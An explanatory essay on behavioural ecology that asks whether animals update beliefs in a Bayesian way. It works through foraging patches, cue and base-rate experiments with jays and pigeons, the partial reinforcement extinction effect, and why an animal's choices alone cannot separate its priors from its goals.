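# How Bayesian are animals? Testing belief updating through behaviour when the animal's goal is unknown

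## What it means for an animal to be Bayesian

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical method for making choices when a relevant fact is uncertain. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the best expected result. Behavioural ecologists, who study how natural selection has shaped what animals do, have used the theory since the late 1970s to model how animals look for food, choose mates and avoid predators. They call an animal Bayesian if it combines what it already had reason to expect with what it has just observed, weighting each as the theory prescribes, and acts on the result.

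Biologists disagree about whether real animals are Bayesian. *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* (Valone, 2024) opens with two quotations that show the range of opinion. Gowaty and Hubbell are surprised that anyone resists the idea that animals use probabilities. Budaev and colleagues find the evidence scant and think animals are mostly poor at using them. Part of the disagreement is about what calling an animal Bayesian implies, which is easier to see once Bayes' theorem is written out.

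### Bayes' theorem in a food patch

Thomas Bayes was an eighteenth-century Presbyterian minister and mathematician. For a possible state of the world S and a piece of evidence A, his theorem is:

P(S | A) = P(A | S) × P(S) / P(A)

P(S) is the prior, the probability of state S before seeing the evidence A. P(A | S) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing A if S is true. P(S | A) is the posterior, the probability of S after seeing A. P(A) is the overall probability of seeing A, summed over every possible state. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

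Valone illustrates the idea with an animal foraging among patches, which are bounded areas of food that the animal depletes as it searches. In Valone's example, half the patches are poor and hold two items each, 40% are medium and hold eight, and 10% are rich and hold twenty. Suppose also that each patch has 40 spots, that the items are placed at random with at most one per spot, and that a bird has checked five spots in a patch and found nothing.

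| Patch | Items | Prior | Chance of five empty spots | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2 | 50% | 76.3% | 0.381 | 75% |
| Medium | 8 | 40% | 30.6% | 0.122 | 24% |
| Rich | 20 | 10% | 2.4% | 0.002 | 0.5% |

The fifth column adds up to 0.506, which is P(A). Each posterior is its row's product divided by 0.506. On arrival, the bird should expect the patch to hold 6.2 items. After five blanks, it should estimate that the patch started with about 3.5, and the chance of food in the next spot has fallen from 15.5% to 10%.

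The same theorem has an odds form, which compares two states directly:

P(S₁ | A) / P(S₂ | A) = [P(S₁) / P(S₂)] × [P(A | S₁) / P(A | S₂)]

The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one state than under the other. Before the search, the odds that the patch was poor rather than rich were 5 to 1. Five blanks are about 32 times more probable in a poor patch than in a rich one, so the odds become roughly 162 to 1. The odds form is useful because it separates the animal's prior odds from the evidence it found in the patch.

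Some unknowns are quantities on a continuous scale, and for these the theorem often reduces to a weighted average. McNamara, Green and Olsson (2006), in *Bayes' theorem and its applications in animal behaviour*, describe a model of a female who inspects males one after another in a year whose average male quality she does not know. Her best estimate of that average is

(1 − a) × prior mean + a × mean of the males seen so far, where a = 1 / (1 + σ²/nν²)

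Here n is the number of males inspected, σ² is the variance among males within a year, and ν² is the variance of the yearly average from one year to the next. If σ² is four times ν², a female's observations get a weight of one fifth after one male, one half after four, and four fifths after sixteen. A Bayesian female should therefore rely more on her prior early in the season and more on her own observations later. She should also rely on her prior for longer in a species whose yearly averages vary little.

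### From belief to action

To decide what to do, an animal needs both a posterior and a currency, the quantity that its behaviour maximises. (Models of perception instead use a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each possible error.) A Bayesian animal chooses the action that gives the most currency on average across all possible states, with each state weighted by its posterior probability.

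In principle, evolution determines the currency. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, treat reproductive value, roughly an animal's expected contribution to future generations, as the common scale for comparing a meal with a risk of death. Ecologists can rarely measure reproductive value in a wild animal, so they usually assume a stand-in such as energy gained per hour, and that assumption is easy to overlook. Green, in *The Future of Optimal Foraging Theory*, recalls that the theorist David Stephens sorted the assumptions behind foraging models into three classes: the decision the animal faces, the currency, and the constraints on what it can do. Green wanted experimenters to consider whether the animal was answering the same question they were asking.

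An animal's currency, the quantity it maximises or minimises, can change its behaviour even when its beliefs stay the same. Green's technical report *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy* (2004) gives an example from calculations by Olsson and Holmgren. If travel between patches exposes a forager to predators, one that minimises its risk of being eaten should stay longer in each patch than one that maximises its rate of finding prey, even if both have the same beliefs about the patch.

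Some choices also don't depend on belief at all. If the males in any one year are nearly identical, the female in the mating model should accept the first she meets, however unsure she is about the yearly average, because she would gain little by searching further. An observer would therefore learn nothing about her prior from watching her.

### Behaving as if

McNamara and colleagues think that researchers will probably never observe directly whether animals have mental constructs that represent priors and posteriors. They add that an animal does not need such constructs to behave as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Behaviour that matches the theorem is therefore called "as-if Bayesian", whatever happens inside the animal.

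Their argument for this runs through a squirrel cracking nuts. Three quarters of the nuts are easy and take one minute on average; the rest are hard and take five. Within each kind, the cracking time follows an exponential distribution, which means that time already spent on a nut of known kind says nothing about how much longer it will take. But the squirrel cannot tell the kinds apart by looking. The longer a nut resists, the more probable it is that the nut is hard, and after t minutes of failure the expected further time is

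1 + 4 / (3e^(−0.8t) + 1) minutes

The expected time left is 2 minutes at the start, about 3.5 after two minutes of trying and about 4.8 after five. A statistician would calculate these figures from the posterior probability that the nut is hard, which rises from 25% to 62% in the first two minutes. The squirrel can arrive at the same estimates by learning from many nuts how the time left depends on the time already spent. It could therefore crack nuts at the best possible rate without ever learning that there are two kinds.

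The as-if claim does not require animals to calculate with probability distributions, which partly answers an objection Valone reports from several critics, that such calculation is too demanding for animals, particularly in complex environments. But if a simple habit can reproduce Bayesian behaviour in the environment where it evolved, then a good match between behaviour and model is weaker evidence than it first appears, and rules of thumb become serious alternatives to the Bayesian account. McNamara and colleagues accept this. They expect natural selection to produce rules that do well in the ancestral environment but are not perfect, and they want researchers to compare Bayesian predictions with those of alternative models. For them, strong evidence would show that behaviour shifts appropriately both when prior information changes and current experience stays the same, and when experience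 changes and the prior stays the same.

### Where priors come from

Classical statisticians have long complained that Bayesians cannot say where their priors come from. McNamara and colleagues reply that animals' priors have two sources.

An animal's prior can come from its ancestry. If a species has lived for many generations among patches, predators or seasons that came in stable proportions, selection will favour individuals that behave as if they knew those proportions. A prior can also come from the animal's own experience. For example, the animal might take the chance of rain today to be the fraction of past days on which it rained. Most priors probably draw on both sources.

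In 1980, McNamara and Houston used an ancestral prior to explain a well-known laboratory result. An animal presses a lever that gives a reward with probability p on each press, until the experimenter switches the reward off for good. Animals give up sooner if p was high. Suppose the animal starts with some expectation that the lever will stop giving rewards, since every food source in nature eventually runs out. If the lever used to give a reward 90% of the time, three failures in a row are 1,000 times more probable if the reward has been switched off than if the lever still works. If it gave a reward 30% of the time, they are only about 3 times more probable. Giving up sooner when p was high is therefore sensible, though it otherwise looks perverse. This is a weak test of the Bayesian view because psychologists had the result before anyone proposed the explanation.

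An animal that gives a possibility a prior probability of zero can never learn that it is true, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. Evidence can overcome a prior that is merely very small. If the odds against a possibility are a million to one, twenty independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in its favour, bring the odds to about even. McNamara and colleagues suggest that some animals may give zero prior probability to an environment without predators, because none of their ancestors lived in one. No amount of quiet in a laboratory could then persuade these animals that they are safe. McNamara and colleagues also imagine a squirrel whose ancestors met owls but never snakes. The squirrel may respond to a snake as if it were an owl and never learn to do otherwise.

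When an animal faces a situation that its evolved rules do not cover, its behaviour may look irrational even though it is following a rule that works well in the wild. Many different rules could have worked equally well there, so theory may be unable to predict which one the animal will use in an experiment. Training also cannot change the ancestral part of a prior, so researchers can study it only indirectly, by comparing populations or species with different histories. Until they make that comparison, they can too easily invoke an ancestral prior whenever an animal fails to do what the model predicts.

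### Patches and the marginal value theorem

Most of the evidence on Bayesian animals comes from foraging, and most of that concerns the decision of when to leave a patch of food. An animal that leaves too early wastes the journey there, but the patch yields less as the animal eats, so staying too long means missing out on better patches.

Eric Charnov solved a version of the problem in 1976. He assumed that food arrives in a smooth flow, that the rate drops the longer a forager stays in a patch, and that the forager maximises its long-term rate of intake, counting the time spent travelling between patches. His marginal value theorem is that the forager should leave each patch when its intake rate there has fallen to the highest average rate it can achieve across the whole environment.

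Suppose every patch starts with 10 grams of seed, and the forager's intake in grams per minute equals the number of grams left. If travel between patches takes one minute, the forager gets the highest long-term average intake by leaving after about 1.15 minutes, when 3.2 grams remain. Its intake at that point is 3.2 grams a minute, the same as the long-term average. If travel takes four minutes, the highest possible average falls to about 1.4 grams a minute, and the forager should stay for 1.94 minutes and leave 1.4 grams behind. Charnov's result predicts more generally that a forager should leave every patch in an environment at the same intake rate, and that it should stay longer in each patch when patches are farther apart.

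The food left behind is the giving-up density, or GUD. Field workers like it because they can measure it after the animal has gone, for instance by sieving a tray of sand. If intake depends only on how much food remains, equal quitting rates mean equal GUDs. A second measure is the giving-up time, the interval between the last item found and departure. In 1974 Krebs, Ryan and Charnov proposed that animals might satisfy the theorem by leaving once a fixed giving-up time had passed without a find. McNamara and colleagues point out that this rule is not optimal, because it ignores everything else the animal has learned in the patch, including how many items it found and how long they took.

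### Oaten brings in chance

Charnov's forager has nothing to learn because its intake follows a known curve, so it only needs to watch its present rate. Real prey come one at a time, at unpredictable moments, in patches that may look alike but hold very different amounts. Charnov thought it would be easy to extend his theorem to cover chance. Allan Oaten replied to that claim in a 1977 paper.

Green sets out what Oaten assumed. The forager knows how prey numbers vary from patch to patch, how capture times depend on the number present, and how long travel takes. It does not know how many prey the present patch holds. Captured prey do not come back. From its general knowledge and its experience so far in the patch, it decides whether to stay, and it uses whichever leaving rule gives the highest value of

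R = EG / (ES + τ)

where EG is the average number of prey caught per patch, ES the average time spent in a patch, and τ the travel time. The prey distribution is the prior and R is the currency.

In such a world a capture removes an item and is also evidence about how many there were. Which effect is larger depends on the prior. In Valone's mixed environment, finding food in the first of a patch's 40 spots raises the chance of food in the next spot from 15.5% to about 25%, because the find makes a medium or rich patch more likely. The bird should then be more inclined to stay. If every patch held exactly six items, the same find would lower the chance from 15% to about 13%, because five items would be left in 39 spots and the bird would have learned nothing about how many there were at the start. It should then be more inclined to leave.

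Iwasa and colleagues proposed in 1981 that Charnov's rule be changed so that a forager leaves when its *expected* intake rate drops to some fixed level. McNamara showed the following year that this rule can also fail when finding food suggests that more remains. A forager that considers only the next few seconds ignores the chance of learning that the patch is rich, and it can sometimes do better by continuing to search a patch that seems poor.

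Green's *Bayesian birds* (1980) examined how much such learning helps by comparing a Bayesian predator with a naive one that searches every patch to the end. His 2004 report repeats the comparison for an experiment by Steven Lima on downy woodpeckers. Each artificial tree had 24 holes. In 60% of the trees all the holes were empty, and in the other 40% exactly twelve held seed. If travelling between trees takes as long as searching four holes, the naive forager averages 0.171 seeds per unit of time, while the best possible rule yields 0.303, over three quarters more. Most of the gain comes from leaving a tree when its first three holes are empty. Under the same rule, a bird that finds nine seeds in its first ten holes should also leave, because it then knows that the other fourteen holes hold only three seeds.

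Oaten's model requires heavy calculations, and theorists have solved it only for particular cases. It covers only patches that a forager cannot tell apart by inspection, which excludes any animal that can smell or see how good a patch is. It also assumes that the forager starts with a correct prior, and does not explain how an animal might acquire one. But unlike Charnov's theorem, it predicts how an animal should respond to what it finds, and how that response should vary with what the animal expected.

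### Belief and goal in a single action

An observer can see when an animal leaves a patch, but not what it expected to find there. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bird leaves as soon as the chance of food in the next spot falls below some minimum, and that it leaves one of Valone's patches after a single empty spot. It may have the correct prior and require a 14% chance, perhaps because searching exposes it to hawks and only good prospects justify the danger. One empty spot then lowers the chance from 15.5% to 13.7%, so it leaves. Or it may care only about food and accept a 10% chance, but have too pessimistic a prior, expecting 70% of patches to be poor and only 5% to be rich. One empty spot then lowers the chance it expects from 11% to 9.9%, so it also leaves. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, although only the first bird has the correct prior.

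## Designing choices that reveal what an animal believes

An experimenter cannot tell the two birds apart by watching one departure, but can choose which decision to give them. A decision can reveal a belief only if the best choice differs between animals with different beliefs. The difference must also matter to the animal, because an animal that gains almost nothing by choosing well has little reason to do so. A question that meets both conditions is decision-relevant, but it is easy to design one that does not meet them.

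### A cue and a base rate

Suppose food is on side A or side B, and a light points to the correct side 80% of the time. Over many trials, the food has been on side A 70% of the time. This base rate gives the animal its prior. On the next trial, the light points to B.

When the light points to B, an animal that ignores the base rate goes to B, because the light is usually right. A Bayesian animal starts with odds of 7 to 3 in favour of A. The light is four times more likely to point to B when the food is there than when it is at A, so the odds become 7 to 12, a probability of about 0.37 for A. The Bayesian animal therefore goes to B as well. When the light points to A, both animals go to A. Their choices never differ, so this test cannot tell them apart, however many trials are run.

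If the base rate is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and fall only to 9 to 4 when the light points to B, a probability of about 0.69 for A. The Bayesian animal now goes to A, while the animal that ignores the base rate still goes to B. But an animal that always goes to A without looking at the light would behave exactly like the Bayesian one, so the experimenter also needs the 70% condition to rule it out.

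| Animal | Base rate 70% | Base rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both | Follows the light, finds food on 80% of trials | Always chooses A, 90% |
| Ignores the base rate | Follows the light, 80% | Follows the light, 80% |
| Ignores the light | Always chooses A, 70% | Always chooses A, 90% |

Only the Bayesian animal changes its policy between the two conditions. It follows the light when the light is more reliable than the base rate, and otherwise it always chooses the more common side.

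McLinn and Stephens (2006), in *What makes information valuable*, derived this rule from a simple model and tested it on captive blue jays. On each trial a jay chose between two stimuli, only one of which led to food, while a third stimulus served as the signal. McLinn and Stephens varied the reliability of the signal and the background probability that a given stimulus was correct. The jays followed a reliable signal in an uncertain environment and ignored an unreliable one in a predictable environment, roughly as the model predicted. They also leaned towards the stimulus that was more often correct, sometimes ignoring a signal that would have helped them, and they ignored the signal when following it would have yielded the same amount of food as ignoring it.

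The tied condition is useful because both policies yield the same expected food, so the jays' preference must have come from something else. They may have underestimated the signal's reliability, or attending to it may have taken effort. In a later experiment with jays, reported in *An experimental analysis of receiver economics*, McLinn and Stephens added a cost to using the signal and concluded that a signal's value depends jointly on cost, reliability and uncertainty.

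### Weak incentives near the optimum

Even the 90% test gives an animal only a small incentive to use the base rate. A Bayesian animal finds food on 90 trials in 100, and one that ignores the base rate finds it on 80. Their choices differ only when the light points to B, which happens on about 26 trials in 100. On those trials the food is at A 18 times and at B 8 times. To do better, an animal that follows the light must notice this imbalance even though it already finds food on most trials. If the base rate were 82%, it would lose only two rewards in 100 by following the light.

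To measure a belief precisely, the experimenter needs to find the point at which the animal switches from one action to the other. But close to that point, the animal loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong action.

The same is true of decisions about time. In the earlier example of patches that start with 10 grams of seed, a forager with a one-minute journey between patches should leave after 1.15 minutes. If it stays for 1.5 minutes, its long-term intake falls by only about 2%, but it leaves 2.2 grams of seed behind instead of 3.2, almost a third less than the theory predicts. A field worker who sieved the tray might conclude that the forager had seriously misjudged its environment, but a 2% loss would give the forager little reason to leave earlier.

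Pigeons respond to the size of the incentive. Fantino (2012), in *Optimal and Non-optimal Behavior Across Species*, describes an experiment he ran with Navarro. To get food, a pigeon had to peck 10 times on half the trials, 40 times on a quarter of them, and 80 or 160 times on the rest. At the start of a trial, the pigeon could expect to need 45 pecks. Ten pecks without food ruled out the shortest requirement and raised the expected number of further pecks to 70. The pigeon's best choice was then to peck an escape key, which started a new trial.

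When a change in the display marked that moment, all the pigeons learned to escape immediately. Without the change, most of them kept pecking to the end of every trial. When Navarro and Fantino reduced the advantage of escaping, the pigeons persisted more, even though escaping was still better. Persistence is therefore poor evidence of a false belief when escaping gains the bird little. Without the marker, the pigeons may also have had trouble keeping track of how many times they had pecked.

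### What information is worth to the animal

The value of a piece of information is how much better an animal can do with it than without it. In the 70% condition the light is worth ten extra rewards per 100 trials, because it raises the best possible success rate from 70% to 80%. In the 90% condition it is worth nothing, because it changes the posterior but never by enough to change the best choice.

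Information cannot have a negative value if collecting it does not reduce an animal's fitness, since the animal can always ignore it. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, show that when collecting information does reduce fitness, an animal may do best to remain ignorant. They suggest this is one reason Bayesian behaviour seems to break down in complex environments. An animal that does not look at a cue may therefore be making a good decision.

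A second cue can also be useless even if it is quite reliable. Rubi and Stephens (2016), in *Should receivers follow multiple signal components?*, modelled an animal that receives a signal with two components, and predicted that it will follow the more reliable one and ignore the other. Suppose that food is equally likely on either side and that one cue is right 80% of the time and another 70%. The animal should follow the better cue even when the two disagree, because that cue is then still right 63% of the time. The weaker cue never changes the choice, so a choice of sides cannot show whether the animal has combined the two.

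McNamara and colleagues describe two similar cases. In their mating model, a female loses little by accepting the first of several near-identical males. In their foraging example, patches vary greatly in how much food they hold but always hold many items. Food then arrives in a nearly smooth flow, so the forager can do about as well as possible by following Charnov's rule. To follow it, the forager needs to learn the average rate of food intake for the environment, but has little need to know the proportions of rich and poor patches. McNamara and colleagues count success in such an environment as evidence of Bayesian behaviour only in a weak sense, because the animal needs to know just one number.

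Animals do not necessarily seek information just to reduce their uncertainty. In an observing-response experiment, a peck may turn on a light that shows whether food is currently available but does not make food more likely. Fantino's review concludes that animals work for such signals only when the news is good or useful. So a pigeon that makes no effort to learn that food is unavailable may still be uncertain whether there is any.

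### Kinds of question

Experimenters have several ways to turn a belief into an action.

| Question | The animal's decision | Relevant belief |
|---|---|---|
| When to leave | Search on in a patch or travel to another | How much food the patch still holds |
| When to switch | Stay with one option or move to an alternative | Which option will pay on this trial |
| How long to wait | Keep waiting for a reward or give up | Whether and when the reward will come |
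| Which hidden sample to take | Choose between unseen items from two containers | The share of good items in each container |
| Whether to decline | Accept an uncertain opportunity or refuse it | Its chance of success and the prospects elsewhere |

An animal's choice between hidden samples, as in the work with apes and parrots that Valone describes, is easy to interpret but shows only which option the animal thinks is better. The experimenter must also make sure that a cruder rule, such as choosing the container with more good items, would lead to the other option. One way is to put more good items in the container where they make up a smaller share of the total.

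The time an animal takes to leave, switch or stop waiting can reveal more about its beliefs than a simple choice can. After nine seconds without food, an animal should keep waiting if it believes that food always comes within ten seconds, but it should have left long ago if it believes that food comes within three seconds or not at all. However, hunger and errors in judging time also affect how long an animal waits, so the time can be harder to interpret than a choice.

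Letting an animal decline a trial can reveal a difference in belief that its choice of side would not. Suppose the animal with the 80% cue and the 70% cue can now refuse the trial in return for a guaranteed reward worth three quarters as much as the food. When the cues agree, the chance of success is 90%, so a Bayesian animal that maximises its average reward should accept. When they disagree, the chance is 63%, so it should decline. An animal that ignores the weaker cue would expect 80% success in both cases and would always accept.

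Whether an animal declines an option also depends on what it expects to find next. Fantino and Abarca used a procedure in which a pigeon searches for a fixed time and then meets either a good option, with an average wait of five seconds for food, or a poor one, with an average wait of twenty. It can accept the option or search again. If half the options are good and each search takes X seconds, a pigeon that accepts only good options waits an average of 2X + 5 seconds for food, ignoring the time spent pecking and eating, so it should accept a poor option only when X is above 7.5. If it believed that only a quarter of the options were good, it should start accepting poor ones when X passed 3.75. Its switching point depends on how common it believes good options are. According to Fantino, pigeons start to accept the poorer option at the search time the models predict.

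### What makes a question fair

Even a choice that depends on what the animal believes can mislead an experimenter if the animal has not had enough experience to learn the odds. In a study that Valone reviews, Vásquez and colleagues gave 24 degus (South American rodents) the same rich tray and poor tray every day for three weeks. How the degus divided their search changed twice, so an experimenter who stopped on day 4 would have reached a different conclusion from one who stopped on day 20. Too much exposure can also spoil a test, because an animal that already knows which tray is rich no longer has to infer anything.

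Fantino and his colleagues turned a well-known puzzle about human reasoning into a task that both people and pigeons could do. The subject saw a blue or green sample and then chose between blue and green. In one condition the sample was uninformative, and blue was correct 67% of the time after either colour. The best policy was always to choose blue, but after a green sample people chose green on 56% of trials, while pigeons chose blue. Hartl and Fantino (1996), in *Choice as a Function of Reinforcement Ratios in Delayed Matching to Sample*, used only four pigeons in each of two experiments, but found that the birds' choices depended on both the sample and how often each colour was rewarded overall.

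Fantino suspected that people did worse because they had spent their lives being rewarded for matching things that look alike. In *Teaching Pigeons to Commit Base-Rate Neglect*, Fantino, Kanevsky and Charlton (2005) gave pigeons a similar history of more than 100 sessions in which the sample was always right, and these pigeons then neglected base rates too. Fantino and colleagues call this the misapplication of a learned rule. A Bayesian could answer that the training gave the birds a strong prior that samples are reliable, which they were slow to give up. The result fits both accounts, but it shows that a pigeon's score depends on its history as well as on the odds in the test.

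The animal must also care about the outcome. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, describes pigeons that received food after each of the first three sets of ten pecks in a trial, but not after the fourth. They took about 5.5 seconds to complete each of the first three sets and almost twice as long to complete the fourth. Other researchers trained pigeons extensively to peck the number of times a numeral indicated, with only some success. A test that uses events that naturally matter to the animal may reveal knowledge that a more arbitrary test misses.

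Experimenters can misjudge which outcome an animal prefers. Williams and Fantino let pigeons choose between one food reward after an average of 30 seconds and two rewards that each took an average of 60 seconds. When the search before each choice lasted between about one and two minutes, the two rewards gave more food per hour. The pigeons preferred the single, earlier reward in all 11 replications. An experimenter who assumed that the pigeons were maximising food per hour might have wrongly concluded that they had not learned the schedules.

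When one kind of mistake does more harm than another, an animal can appear to disregard good evidence. A model in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024) predicts that animals will heed reliable information mainly when their environment is very uncertain or when good senses take few resources to maintain. Otherwise they may combine sharp senses with a constant bias, as African savanna herbivores do when they stay ready to flee. An antelope may be right to run from a harmless noise even if it thinks a predator is unlikely.

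The animal may also be able to sense the answer. McNamara and colleagues note that some rodents may be able to smell how much food a patch contains. A rodent that quickly leaves a poor tray could then look like a skilled Bayesian searcher when it has only smelled that there were few seeds. If the smell were faint, its effect would be harder to detect in the data, because it would shift the animal's expectation before the search but still leave it something to learn. In the ape experiments that Valone reviews, the researchers ran controls to rule out cues about the hidden item from sight, sound, smell or touch.

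Lastly, the task must be one that the animal's evolved rules can handle. McNamara and colleagues give this warning about novel situations in general, and Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, gives it about conditioning experiments. Tasks that use social cues may not meet this requirement. Models predict that the behaviour of others becomes a less reliable guide in uncertain environments, and Heinen and Stephens, in *Blue jays, Cyanocitta cristata, devalue social information in uncertain environments*, found that jays relied on it less in such environments. An animal that evolved to expect this might discount a social cue even if the experimenter had made it reliable.

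### The partial reinforcement extinction effect

In the earlier lever result, animals kept pressing for longer after rewards stopped if rewards had been rare. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and they long treated it as a puzzle about learning. If each reward strengthens a habit and each unrewarded trial weakens it, partial reward should produce a weak habit that disappears quickly.

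McNamara and Houston propose that the animal is judging whether its food source has run out. If the lever used to deliver food on 90% of presses, three unrewarded presses in a row are strong evidence that the food has run out. Equally strong evidence takes ten unrewarded presses if the lever delivered food on 50% of presses, and 66 if it did so on 10%. The animal that persists longest may therefore be no slower to learn than the others, because each unrewarded press gave it weaker evidence.

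Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, reports that the effect is proportional. When only one training trial in ten brings a reward, animals take ten times as many unrewarded trials to stop responding. The simple lever calculation does not predict that ratio, since a single failure should convince an animal that has been rewarded every time that rewards have stopped. Gallistel argues that animals track rewards per unit of time instead. If rewards arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance of receiving none in time t is e^(−λt). The likelihood ratio in favour of a shut-off is therefore e^(λt), which depends only on λt, the expected number of rewards by then. At a tenth of the rate, the same evidence takes ten times as long to build up.

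Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, found evidence against this version. If rats track the rate of reward, then once the food stops they should stop responding sooner to a cue that brought two pellets per trial than to one that brought a single pellet. Harris and colleagues found no reliable difference, although rats did persist longer with a cue that had brought food on only half its trials. This result doesn't contradict the lever calculation, because the one-pellet and two-pellet cues had both brought food on every trial.

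Another finding by Harris and colleagues is a problem for both versions. They trained rats with a cue, A, and with a combination of A and another cue, X. Reward followed A alone only some of the time but followed the combination every time. Once the rewards ended, the rats were equally slow to stop responding to each. A rat that estimated the chance of reward separately for each should have stopped responding to the combination sooner. Harris and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from what rats learn about unrewarded trials, and that rats carry this learning over from one cue to another.

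There are also simpler explanations. According to the review *Avian Emotions*, when trials follow one another closely, a partially rewarded animal can learn to respond while it still remembers going unrewarded on the previous trial. When rewards stop, its situation then changes less than that of an animal that has always been rewarded. The effect is widespread, but Cazares, in *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, did not find it when mice learned that a cue no longer predicted something unpleasant.

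The Bayesian account therefore shows that persistence after partial reward can be sensible, but not that animals persist for that reason. A better test would be to give animals the same recent rewards but vary how often their earlier food sources had run out. A Bayesian animal should give up sooner if it had seen many sources run out. The experimenter would also have to match the number of unrewarded trials, because Harris and colleagues found that those trials can make rats persist.

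## Why choices alone may not separate beliefs from goals

An experimenter can avoid all of these mistakes and still be unable to tell what an animal believes. Suppose a hare is feeding in a clearing where a fox may be hiding. If the hare stays and the clearing is safe, it gains B, the value of the meal. If it stays and the clearing is dangerous, it loses C on average. If it leaves, it gets 0. While it feeds, it listens for noises that might come from a fox.

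Let o be the hare's prior odds of danger, and let L be the likelihood ratio in favour of a fox, given what the hare has heard. The hare's posterior odds of danger are then o × L. On average, staying is worth

P(safe) × B − P(dangerous) × C

This is negative when the odds of danger are greater than B/C. The hare should therefore leave once o × L exceeds B/C, which is the same as saying that it should leave once

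L > B / (oC)

Two hares with different beliefs and goals can have the same threshold for leaving. The first thinks that 10% of clearings are dangerous (prior odds of 1/9), and it treats the harm from danger as three times the benefit of the meal. Its threshold is 1 ÷ (1/9 × 3) = 3. The second thinks that 25% of clearings are dangerous (prior odds of 1/3), and it treats the harm and the benefit as equal. Its threshold is 1 ÷ (1/3 × 1) = 3. Both hares leave as soon as the noises are more than three times as probable with a fox as without one. An observer sees them leave at the same moment and can't tell that the first hare puts the chance of a fox at 25% at that point, while the second puts it at 50%.

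There are many more such hares.

| Prior probability of danger | Prior odds, o | C/B | Threshold | Threshold if prior odds triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99 | 33 | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |

The observer can measure the threshold more precisely by watching for longer, but the threshold depends only on o multiplied by C/B. Neither the hare's prior nor its stakes are identifiable, because other combinations of belief and goal predict the same behaviour. Researchers who fitted models to the choices of mice likewise could not tell pessimism from risk aversion.

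### What updating still reveals

The last column of the table shows what the observer can still test. If foxes become more common and the prior odds of danger triple, every hare's threshold should drop from 3 to 1. The observer can check this without knowing any hare's prior or how much it fears foxes. McNamara and colleagues asked for this kind of evidence.

The size of the drop matters as well as its direction. A hare that ignores how common foxes are would keep its threshold at 3. A hare that takes full account of its prior but underreacts to noises, treating a likelihood ratio of 9 as if it were 3 and one of 4 as if it were 2, would cut its threshold to a ninth. The cut is this large because the hare needs a much bigger change in the noises to offset the change in its prior, though it may look like an overreaction to the foxes.

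The test can miss errors. If a hare underreacts to its prior odds and to the noises by the same proportion, its threshold will still drop to a third. The observer could catch this error by changing the stakes instead. Tripling C should cut a Bayesian hare's threshold to a third, but it would cut this hare's threshold further, for example to a ninth. The observer would have to know that C really tripled for the hare.

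Both tests assume that nothing else changes. If foxes keep the hares from feeding for several days, the hares will be hungrier and the meal will be worth more to them. Suppose B rises by half while the prior odds triple. The threshold then drops only to 1.5, and the observer may wrongly conclude that the hares have underestimated the number of foxes.

The hares must also have learned about the change. If they have noticed only a doubling of the odds, their threshold will again be 1.5, but this time the observer would be right about the underestimate. And the noises must mean the same as before. If the newly arrived foxes are quieter than the old ones, the same rustle is weaker evidence of a fox.

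The test shows whether an animal revises its beliefs in the right proportion, but a hare can pass it with a badly mistaken prior. In the table, the hare that expects a fox in 1% of clearings and the one that expects a fox in 50% both respond correctly when the odds triple.

### When the value of food depends on the unknown

Economists face a version of this problem with people, because they often infer beliefs from bets. If a woman prefers a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays £10 if it stays dry, they conclude that she thinks rain is more likely. But if she would need a taxi in the rain, £10 may be worth more to her on a wet day. Economists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of the prize depends on the thing she is uncertain about.

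Similarly, suppose a bird in winter can store seeds in one place it can reach only if the night is cold, or in another it can reach only if the night is mild, and it chooses the first. It may think a cold night has a probability of 60% and value a seed equally on either night. Or it may think a cold night has a probability of only one third but value a seed three times as much when it is cold. In both cases the first place is worth one and a half times as much as the second, so the bird should make the same choice. In general, multiplying the probability of any state by some number and dividing the value of everything in that state by the same number does not change the predicted choices.

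Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, distinguishes four types of state-dependent utility and argues that any complete solution must draw on preferences that go beyond choices. A person might be able to report such preferences, for example by comparing how much she would enjoy £10 on a wet day and on a dry day, even though she can't choose the weather. An animal can reveal its preferences only through choices, so Baccelli's conclusion is a bigger problem for biologists than for economists.

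How serious the problem is depends on what the animal is uncertain about. A seed feeds a bird equally well whether it came from a rich patch or a poor one, so an observer can reasonably assume that the seed's value does not depend on the richness of the patch. This assumption is much riskier if the bird is uncertain about the weather, the length of the winter or the presence of a predator, since all of these can change how much it needs food. Even with rich and poor patches, the observer needs to know how the animal weighs food against time, effort and danger.

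### Almost any efficient rule is Bayesian for some prior

If each hare in the table is Bayesian, which hares would not be? Statisticians have a general answer, the complete class theorem. Roughly, every admissible decision rule is the best rule for some prior. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one.

Suppose that in one minute the hare hears no noises, one noise, or at least two, with these probabilities:

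| | None | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe clearing | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Dangerous clearing | 20% | 30% | 50% |

A hare that leaves only if it hears two or more noises will abandon a safe clearing 10% of the time and stay in a dangerous one 50% of the time. A hare that leaves only if it hears exactly one noise will abandon a safe clearing 30% of the time and stay in a dangerous one 70% of the time. The second hare does worse in both states, so its rule is inadmissible, and no prior could justify it as long as the hare wants to eat and to avoid foxes.

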